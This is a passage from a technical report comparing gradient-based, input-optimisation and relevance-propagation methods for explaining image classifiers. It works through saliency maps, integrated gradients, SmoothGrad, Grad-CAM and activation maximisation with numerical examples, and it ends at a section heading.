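# Gradient-based, input-optimisation and relevance-propagation methods for explaining image classifiers: a comparison

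## What it means to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "car" and "truck" or "malignant" and "benign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained rather than given hand-written rules. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example images. The network may be very accurate, but its answers come without reasons. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier responds to tumours or to a marking that one scanner leaves on images has to investigate the network after training.

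Most explanation methods produce a heatmap, which scores each pixel or region of one image by its importance to the classifier's output. Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the image. Input-optimisation methods search for an image or a mask that changes the output in a chosen way. Relevance-propagation methods distribute the output backwards through the network. Their heatmaps of the same image can differ greatly, partly because the methods measure different things.

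### Scores and gradients

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three in a colour image). These numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a convolutional network, the type that Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) describe in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, neurons in the early layers take their inputs from small patches and reuse the same weights across the whole image. Pooling layers in between shrink the result, typically by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

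The last layer has one neuron per class, and the number it gives a class is that class's score. Scores can take any value. Most networks then turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(car) = exp(S_car) / (sum of exp(S) over all classes)

A class's probability can change even when its score does not. Suppose a network has only the classes "car" and "truck" and gives both a score of 2, so that each has a probability of 50%. If something in the image lowers the truck score to 0, the probability of "car" rises to 88%, although the car score is still 2. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses scores for this reason. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the softmax probability of a brain-scan classifier, so it is useful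 to check that two heatmaps explain the same quantity before comparing them.

The gradient of a score is a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass from the score to the image, multiplying rates of change along the way. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the rate by each input's weight, and at a ReLU, it leaves the rate unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, whereas an explanation keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation down to the pixels.

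For example, a small network might take two pixels as input, a dim one on the left (0.2) and a white one on the right (1.0). Neuron A computes ReLU(3 × left + right), neuron B computes ReLU(2 × left − right), and the car score is A + 4B. For this image, A is 1.6 and B is 0 because its sum is −0.6, so the score is 1.6. No gradient passes through B while its sum is negative, so the gradient of the score comes only from A and is 3 for the left pixel and 1 for the right. These values hold only for similar images. If the left pixel rises above 0.5 while the right stays the same, B becomes active and the gradient for the left pixel jumps from 3 to 11.

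### Four questions, four answers

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish between questions that are hard to tell apart from a heatmap alone. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. They define a pixel's sensitivity as the square of its gradient entry, so the sensitivities sum to the squared length of the gradient. In the two-pixel network, the sensitivities are 9 and 1, and their sum of 10 has no particular connection to the score of 1.6. Montavon and colleagues conclude that sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?"

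"What makes this image a car?" is a different question, and answering it means splitting up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) built layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for this purpose in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They point out that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there, so the gradient cannot be expected to account for the score. LRP passes the score back layer by layer, and each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it. In the two-pixel network, A receives the whole 1.6 and divides it in proportion to each pixel's contribution, giving 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the left pixel and 1.0 to the right. The right pixel has the larger share even though the left pixel had the higher sensitivity.

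Activation maximisation addresses a third question, which is what the network's ideal car looks like. Instead of analysing the given photograph, it adjusts an image step by step until the score for a class is as high as possible. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the ideal input for the two-pixel network has a white left pixel and a black right one, and scores 11. The right pixel is black in this ideal input even though it earned the most credit in the actual image.

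Mask optimisation finds the regions of a given image that the score depends on, or those that are enough to sustain it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, frame this as two games. The deletion game is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and the preservation game is to find the smallest region that keeps the score up when everything else is removed. In the small network, blacking out the left pixel lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.0, while blacking out the right pixel raises it to 2.2, because the right pixel was suppressing B. By this test, the left pixel supports the car score and the right one works against it, the reverse of what the shares of 0.6 and 1.0 suggest.

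All of these numbers are correct. Other weights could bring the answers closer together, but training is not guaranteed to find them. The answers to the mask question also depend on what counts as removing part of the image. Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the meaning of the changes made to the input, and a grey patch, random noise and a blur are different changes. The value that stands for missing information is called the baseline, which was black in the small network.

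In this report, a gradient-based method is one whose heatmap consists of gradients or of something computed directly from them. Activation maximisation and mask optimisation also use the gradient at every step to decide how to adjust the image or the mask, but they are input-optimisation methods.

The answers also differ in scope, since the ideal car describes a class and the others concern one photograph. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) illustrated why this matters in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They trained a simple classifier on four measurements to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others, and then computed an explanation for each flower. Setosa flowers were classified as not versicolor because their petals were smaller, and virginica flowers because their petals were larger. Averaging the explanations over both species could cancel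 out these two reasons and make petal size look unimportant. Describing a whole class by one ideal image has a similar problem, since a class may have several quite different typical members.

### How the families arose

Two of the three families date from 2009. In June, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced and named activation maximisation, using networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. In December, Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining single decisions by the local gradient of the class probability. Interest grew once convolutional networks began to win image-recognition contests. In late 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to project a network's internal activity back to the pixels, and tested which parts of an image mattered by covering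 them up. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues applied both 2009 ideas to a network with 1,000 classes. They produced ideal images for whole classes and, for single photographs, saliency maps, which are heatmaps made from the size of the gradient. LRP followed in 2015, although Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and others with an earlier propagation method for hierarchical networks. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi introduced methods that optimise a mask over the image. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, appeared the same year.

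Most of this work assumed convolutional networks with ReLUs. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. The four questions apply to any classifier, but not all of the methods carry over to transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier attribution method (one that produces heatmaps) that was reliable on every family of vision transformer.

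### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to image classifiers.

Either property can occur without the other. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, their study of breast scans, that a heatmap may highlight a lesion even though altering that region has little effect on the classifier's prediction. A faithful heatmap may also look wrong to a doctor because the classifier relies on something medically irrelevant, in which case the explanation is good but the classifier is bad. In an example from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017),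 the smallest region of a seal photograph that sufficed for the classifier contained bits of face and whiskers that a person would struggle to recognise, yet the classifier was over 90% confident that it showed a seal.

Asking people to rate heatmaps therefore does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

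Annotators can draw a box around a car in a photograph, but the box only records where the car is. As Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues observe, no such annotation exists for the evidence the model used, which may lie outside the box. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the heatmap also marks pixels on the leaf. The explanation method may have made a mistake, or the network may have learned that such butterflies sit on leaves.

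Anyone who has an image classifier's weights can read off every multiplication, but there is no agreed rule for reducing millions of multiplications to one value per pixel. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, attributes the difficulty of explaining a model to the fact that its decision process is not directly observable. For image classifiers, this seems only half right. Every operation in the two-pixel network is visible, yet it is still unclear whether the right pixel deserves credit for feeding A or blame for suppressing B. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two heatmaps is correct is usually an ill-posed question.

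A claim about the network can still be false once the question and the baseline are fixed. For example, a heatmap that showed the left pixel having no influence on the car score would be wrong on every reading above. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs, so it is more useful to know how often and how badly it fails.

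Experiments can only indirectly estimate whether a heatmap shows the evidence a network used. If a researcher hides the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and the network's score falls, the heatmap may have found the evidence, or the network may be reacting to an image unlike anything in its training. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of unnatural images from faults in the model or the explanation method. They instead set mathematical requirements for explanation methods. A proof holds for every network that meets its conditions, and it can show that two methods must agree or that a method must violate some requirement. People can still disagree about whether the requirement is worth having.

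Deletion tests remove regions in the order a heatmap ranks them and record how the score falls. They examine the actual network on actual photographs, but removing regions produces strange images. Researchers can also create cases where the right answer is known, for instance by training a network on pictures in which only one known feature predicts the label. Results from these cases may not carry over to networks trained on ordinary photographs. Another test replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned, but a heatmap that changes may still be unfaithful. Studies with people show whether heatmaps help someone predict a classifier's behaviour or catch its mistakes, and work on real classifiers shows whether a heatmap has ever helped someone find a fault that other checks then confirmed.

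## Gradient-based methods: how the score responds to change

Every method in this family begins with a backward pass, which gives the rate at which a class score changes with each pixel. The simplest methods display these rates directly. Later ones multiply them by another quantity or average them over several images, usually to correct a flaw in the plain gradient.

### Saliency maps

Baehrens and colleagues explain predictions using gradients of the class probability. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how quickly.

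Simonyan and colleagues justified a similar calculation for deep networks by comparing them with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight measures its influence. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to any one photograph it behaves almost like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. A pixel in a colour photograph has three gradient entries, and the saliency map keeps the largest, ignoring its sign:

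saliency of a pixel = max over red, green and blue of |∂S/∂x|

Computing a map takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They filled in the rest of each object with a colour-based step, and the resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest. The winner, which had trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are, though this is not evidence of faithfulness.

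A saliency map drops the gradient's sign, so it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The two-pixel network from the previous section computes its car score as ReLU(3 × left + right) + 4 × ReLU(2 × left − right). If the left pixel is 0.6 and the right pixel is 1.0, the gradient is 11 for the left pixel and −3 for the right. Brightening the right pixel slightly would therefore lower the score, but the saliency map shows only the magnitudes, 11 and 3.

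Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) say in *SmoothGrad* that the usefulness of the gradient's sign depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the standard test set are always white on black, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. In photographs, a ball would have a positive gradient if it were white on a dark background, but a negative one if it were dark on a bright background. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet.

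Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient entries, so it also loses their sign. Its values sum to the squared length of the gradient and cannot be shares of the score. Adding 100 to the car score of every image would leave the values unchanged, and doubling the weights of the last layer would double the score but quadruple the values.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient entry by the pixel's own value gives something closer to a share:

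attribution of pixel i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of a pixel's value and its gradient as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the pixel were set to zero. Calculating it takes no more computation than a saliency map. For the original two-pixel image (0.2 and 1.0, with gradients of 3 and 1), it gives 0.6 and 1.0, the same values as LRP.

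These products add up to the score of 1.6. Montavon and colleagues explain that the products sum exactly to the score in any ReLU network without biases, because multiplying all of an image's pixels by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number. Biases break this rule. If neuron A had a bias of 1, the score would be 2.6, but the gradient would not change and the products would still sum to 1.6. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a separate group of methods that also distribute the biases' contribution over the pixels.

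The individual values can be wrong even when their total is correct. For the right pixel, the product predicts that blacking it out will lower the score by 1.0, but the score rises by 0.6 because neuron B, which the gradient leaves out, switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues make this objection to gradients in general, since a ReLU that does not fire has a gradient of zero even though its inactivity can affect the output.

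Multiplying the gradient by the input also has side effects. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is stored as zero, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the heatmap, however much the classifier depends on it. Sharp edges in the photograph can produce sharp edges in the heatmap where the gradient has none, so the heatmap may look more precise than a saliency map partly because it contains detail copied from the photograph.

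### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

A zero gradient can also occur where the output has levelled off. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanation becomes a list of zeros wherever the class probability is flat, even if the inputs were what raised it to that level. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, looks for the missing influence by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline image b and the actual image x:

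attribution of pixel i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b) dα

In practice, a program changes the baseline into the image in small steps, runs a forward and a backward pass at each one, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its total change in value. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of that difference, and they advise checking the sum each time and adding steps if needed. The method therefore takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a saliency map.

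The result depends on the baseline. For the two-pixel image, the exact values are:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Mid-grey | 4 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| White | 8 | −6.4 | 0 | −6.4 |

On the path from black, B never becomes active, so integrated gradients gives the same result as gradient times input and also misses B. On the path from white, B is active for the first five eighths, and its loss accounts for much of the −6.4. The right pixel receives no attribution because it is white in both images, which is the black-ball problem in reverse. The rows do not contradict one another, because they compare the image's score of 1.6 with different baseline scores (0, 4 or 8).

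Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it an elephant score of zero. If that photograph were used as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. They use a black image. Random noise would also qualify, but black may show edges more cleanly.

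Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the condition on the score. They believe it seemed workable only because softmax pushes the probabilities of most classes towards zero. When they gave a black image to DETR, a network that finds and labels objects, it still produced boxes and class scores. They argue that the user should choose a baseline image, accept whatever output the model gives for it, and present the heatmap as an explanation of the difference between that output and the output for the image being explained. This seems right, and it means a heatmap from integrated gradients is incomplete without its baseline.

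Gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zero image as its baseline, because it equals integrated gradients from that image with a single step, taken at the photograph. One step can be very inaccurate. From the white baseline, it would give the left pixel −2.4 instead of −6.4, while 20 steps give −6.24.

An all-zero input is not always a black image, because programs often rescale pixels before the network receives them. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) compared two equivalent digit classifiers, one taking pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient times input differed, as did integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients from a black image were the same for both networks. Specifying the baseline as a picture instead of a number avoids this particular problem.

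### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. A few pixels can have such large gradients that the rest of the map looks black unless the largest values are capped. The speckle could accurately show what the network responds to, or it could come from gradients that change sharply between almost identical images.

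In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found a reason to expect gradients to change sharply in deep networks. They first studied networks that take a single number as input, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but in a 24-layer network the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

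Their proof considers the paths from input to output that pass only through active neurons. For a typical pair of inputs, each input activates half the neurons in a layer, and a quarter are active for both. Only half the neurons active for one input are therefore active for the other, so the share of paths that the two inputs have in common halves with every layer. The correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L after L layers, which is below 0.001 after ten. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. With suitable rescaling, the predicted correlation in a 100-layer residual network is 0.7.

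These results are for untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, so their theorem makes shattering a plausible but unproven cause of speckled heatmaps. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trained network. They added noise too faint for a person to see, in small steps, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every image correctly.

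Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum over the n copies of the gradient of S at (x + noise)

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and found little change beyond 50 copies, so a typical map takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. In the two-pixel network, noise of 20% activates neuron B in about 9% of copies and changes the gradient from 3 and 1 to an average of roughly 3.7 and 0.6. The averaged map therefore includes the effect of B, which the plain gradient omits, but it no longer gives the slope at the actual image.

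Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients. They were judging plausibility, but if the scattered pixels do matter to the network, averaging them away makes the heatmap less faithful. The improvement was greatest for objects on uniform backgrounds, though Smilkov and colleagues allow that noise may simply affect some textures more than others. The review by Wang and colleagues describes another hypothesis, that the speckle comes from irrelevant features that happen to activate ReLUs. It also describes a method that blocks gradients whose product with the neuron's activation is below a threshold. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad with about 50 copies, still calls it uncertain whether this speckle reflects real features of the model.

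### Grad-CAM

Another way to avoid speckle is to stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops at the last convolutional layer. Its output is a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern is present at each location. Late layers represent fairly abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, while keeping some information about position.

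Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, a_k, and then adds up the maps A_k using these weights:

a_k = average over all cells of ∂S/∂A_k

heatmap = ReLU(sum over k of a_k × A_k)

If a wheel map has a large positive weight for "car" and a fur map has a negative one, cells that contain wheels become bright and cells that contain fur become dark. The final ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the heatmap omits evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because maps without it sometimes also highlighted other objects. The method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, the least computation of these methods.

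In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the feature maps measured 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, and programs enlarge the grid smoothly to fit the picture. A Grad-CAM heatmap can separate a cat from the dog beside it, but it does not show whether the network used the cat's stripes or its ears. Selvaraju and colleagues restored the detail by multiplying the heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a modified backward pass. Earlier layers give finer grids, but they found that maps from those layers separated classes much less well.

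Grad-CAM also has a baseline problem, because multiplying feature maps by gradients treats an all-zero feature map as the baseline, and there may be no image that produces one. Cui and Fan raise this objection against LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights every cell by its own gradient and discards negative gradients. They instead integrate from the feature maps that the network produces for a black image. Using 5,000 ImageNet images and VGG, a convolutional network, they measured the error as the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in score that the attributions should explain. Most of the improvement over LayerCAM came from keeping the negative gradients. At the last of the network's five stages, this reduced the error from 17.1 to 0.87, and integrating over 256 steps reduced it to 0.13. At the first stage, the errors were 287.7, 9.3 and 0.18.

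The test checks only the total, so a heatmap that gave the entire difference to one corner pixel would have an error of zero. Cui and Fan, however, regard a sufficiently small error as good reason to trust a method.

### Changing the gradient without changing the answer

All these methods assume that the gradient of a score reveals something about how the network classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, challenge that assumption with a simple property of softmax. Suppose someone adds the same quantity g(x), which may depend on the image in any way, to every class score. Each term in the softmax formula is then multiplied by exp(g(x)), and this factor cancels:

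exp(S_car + g) / (sum of exp(S + g) over all classes) = exp(S_car) / (sum of exp(S) over all classes)

Adding the same function g to every class score leaves the network's probabilities unchanged for every image, but it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of g. In the two-pixel network, for example, adding 10 × right to both the car and truck scores would change the car gradient from (3, 1) to (3, 11). The right pixel would then look more important than the left, although no decision would have changed.

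*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19. After the alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the scores kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

Explaining the probabilities instead makes the gradient almost vanish when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of a probability P is P(1 − P) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the factor P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 when the network is undecided to 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure. Explaining the difference between the scores avoids both problems, because g cancels in the subtraction and there is no shrinking factor. Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a similar subtraction for networks with many classes, taking the average weight over all classes away from each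 class's weights in the last layer. Explaining a difference, however, changes the question from "why car?" to "why car rather than the alternatives?"

The demonstration shows that a network can classify well without having informative gradients. It does not show that heatmaps of ordinary networks are wrong, because g has to be added deliberately. But standard training rewards only correct probabilities, which are the same whatever g is, so Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. They suggest that a classifier's scores contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient shows how to make an image more typical of its class. If so, a saliency map may highlight features that are typical of cars but do not distinguish them from trucks.

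### Vision transformers

In vision transformers, attention weights determine how much information each patch of the image receives from every other patch, and these weights depend on the image too. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, argue that this makes the plain gradient a mixture of two things. They write each layer as an operation L(X) applied to the layer's input X, plus a constant. The product rule then splits the layer's gradient into two parts:

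gradient = L(X) + (rate of change of L) × X

The first part, called the effective transformation, describes what the layer does to this input. The second part, operator variation, describes how the operation would change if the input changed slightly. In a ReLU network the second part is zero almost everywhere, because a ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, and a tiny change in the input does not normally switch that multiplier.

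When a layer's multiplier depends on its input, changes in the multiplier can affect the gradient much more than the multiplier's own value does. Suppose a layer multiplies a single number x by 0.5 + 0.01 × sin(1000x). The multiplier stays between 0.49 and 0.51, but near x = 1 the gradient varies between about −9.5 and 10.5. The multiplier therefore describes what the layer did to x better than the gradient does.

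DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues built on this diagnosis, drops the second part by treating attention weights and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass. The remaining part often contains a grid pattern caused by cutting the image into patches. To reduce this pattern, DAVE repeats the calculation on slightly rotated and otherwise shifted copies of the image with added noise, moves each result back into its original position, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the image. The experiments used 50 copies, which requires a similar amount of computation to SmoothGrad.

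In one test, Wróbel and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph of that class. An evenly spread heatmap would score 25%. On the standard ViT-B model, the older methods were not far above chance: gradient times input scored 32.7%, SmoothGrad 34.3% and integrated gradients 39.9%. DAVE scored 60.2%, slightly ahead of the best competitor, a version of LRP adapted to transformers, which scored 58.4%. On DeiT-III, a transformer with a different training recipe, DAVE led the best competitor by more, with 65.8% against 53.8%. A second test measured how much attribution fell inside a box drawn around the object. DAVE came first on three of four models, but on ViT-B it scored 78.6% against the leader's 80.8%.

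SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies, so its low scores suggest that noise averaging alone does not explain DAVE's advantage. But the scores are for the complete procedure, so they do not separate the effect of dropping operator variation from that of averaging over rotated copies. Dropping operator variation also omits a real part of how the score responds to change. If a patch matters mainly because it directs attention to another patch, much of its influence is in the omitted part. Wróbel and colleagues reply that averaging over nearby images brings back the stable part of this dependence. But the averaged quantity is still the effective transformation, which attributes the score to patches whose content reaches it, not to those that determined how that content got there.

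## Input optimisation: searching for an image or a mask

Input optimisation repeatedly computes the gradient and changes an image or a mask in the direction it indicates, often hundreds of times. Activation maximisation can change every pixel freely, whereas mask optimisation can only hide or keep parts of a given photograph. Both tend to find unnatural patterns that change the score very efficiently. Most refinements try to rule out such patterns without predetermining what the result will look like.

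### Building an image for a class

Erhan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to hidden neurons in networks trained without labels. In a classifier, the obvious choice is the neuron that gives a class its score. Simonyan and colleagues search for the image x with the highest value of

S_car(x) − λ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on extreme pixel values. Their program starts from an image of zeros, calculates the gradient of this expression, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

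In the two-pixel network, repeated gradient steps reveal that darkening the right pixel can raise the car score, which the gradient at the original image does not show. The score is ReLU(3 × left + right) + 4 × ReLU(2 × left − right), and the original image has a left pixel of 0.2 and a right pixel of 1.0. Suppose each step changes a pixel by 0.05 times its gradient, with no penalty and with values kept between 0 and 1. During the first three steps, only neuron A is active, and the left pixel rises to 0.65. Neuron B then switches on, and the gradient for the right pixel changes from 1 to −3. The next seven steps turn the right pixel black, and the score ends at 11.

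A penalty with λ = 11 would leave the left pixel at 0.5 and the score at 5.5, because it pulls pixels towards zero. In Simonyan and colleagues' network, zero represents the average training image, so the penalty pulls pixels towards a dull average colour. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. Such images produce a strong class response but often look unnatural.

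Montavon and colleagues write the objective with the logarithm of the class probability in place of the score:

log P(car) − λ × (sum of the squared pixel values)

An image can also raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, as in the earlier truck example. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising this probability, but the pictures were less distinct than those produced by maximising the class score.

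### The choice of prior

A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers, and almost all combinations of them look like noise. Training adjusts the network's responses to photographs but leaves its responses to other images largely unconstrained. An unrestricted search can therefore reach a very high score with an image that doesn't resemble anything. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* describes a common form of this problem, in which fine stripes and similar high-frequency patterns strongly activate trained neurons even though people can often barely see them.

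Researchers add a prior, a preference for images that look natural. Simple priors penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image during the search. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* also lists shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step, so that a pattern that depends on one exact position no longer works. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that simple methods could match the best pictures of the time, and that the remaining defects often came from the optimisation itself. An ugly image may therefore result from a poor search and be weak evidence about the network.

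A more ambitious prior is a second model, trained on photographs, that estimates how probable any image is. Montavon and colleagues call this model an expert and replace the penalty with its output:

log P(car | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, P(car | x) × p(x) equals p(x | car) × P(car), and P(car) is the same for every image. So if both models are accurate, the search finds the most probable image of a car.

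A strong prior may hide faults from a person checking the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a high car score to anything with a number plate. With a weak prior, the search might produce an unrealistic image of floating plates, which would reveal the fault. With a strong prior, it would produce a complete car with a plate on it, because plates in photographs are attached to cars. Montavon and colleagues recommend different priors for different purposes. For checking a model, they warn that a prior fitted too closely to the data could hide failures, and suggest that a preference for natural colours may be enough. For learning about a class that the network already recognises correctly, they are more concerned that a weak prior may lead to images far from any real example.

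They also compared three restraints on the search, using a small network that classified handwritten digits: a penalty on distance from the average digit, an expert, and a generator. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. All three restraints produced digits that the classifier recognised with full certainty, but only the expert and the generator produced sharp, realistic ones. The classifier's certainty therefore did not indicate whether an image was representative.

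### Searching with a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator for photographs. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from the activity in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. They optimise the code y and leave the pixels to the generator G:

(activation of the chosen neuron for the image G(y)) − λ × (size of y)

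The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image and then through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, which substantially improved the pictures.

The images looked almost real, but Nguyen and colleagues had tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the most realistic results. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. Recognisability is therefore evidence only that an image is plausible, and that plausibility could come mostly from the generator.

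To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered these by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces, swapping the colour channels, or blurring them. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, but still tended to produce coherent pictures for the ordinary ones. The layout, colours and sharpness of the images therefore depend at least partly on the classifier. However, the alterations were drastic, and the experiment cannot show whether a smaller detail, such as the number of legs on a dog, comes from the classifier or the generator.

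A second experiment concerned generated images that did not show a complete object. Images for "school bus" often had the bus off to one side, and many dog images were patches of fur. Only about 2% of the training photographs of school buses showed the whole bus in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved those photographs into a separate class, did the same for four other classes, and trained a new network. The images generated for the new school bus class showed entire buses with wheels and windows. This suggests that the incomplete buses came from the variety of the training photographs, not from a defect in the method.

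Comparing different networks is harder. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, whose features the generator had learned to invert, worse for GoogLeNet, and worst for ResNet-50, although all three networks had been trained on the same photographs. The decline could be due to a mismatch between generator and classifier, or to the greater depth of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, which may disturb the gradient. In either case, a blurrier picture does not mean that the network has learned the concept less precisely.

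The prior also weakens one argument for synthetic images. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, it is unclear whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a synthesised image makes it more likely that the neuron responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may add grass because lawn mowers usually stand on it. A better check would be to remove the grass from the synthetic image and measure how far the activation falls. Their experiments did not test whether the pictures help people predict a network's behaviour, and did not include networks altered to produce misleading pictures.

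### Reconstructing an image from its features

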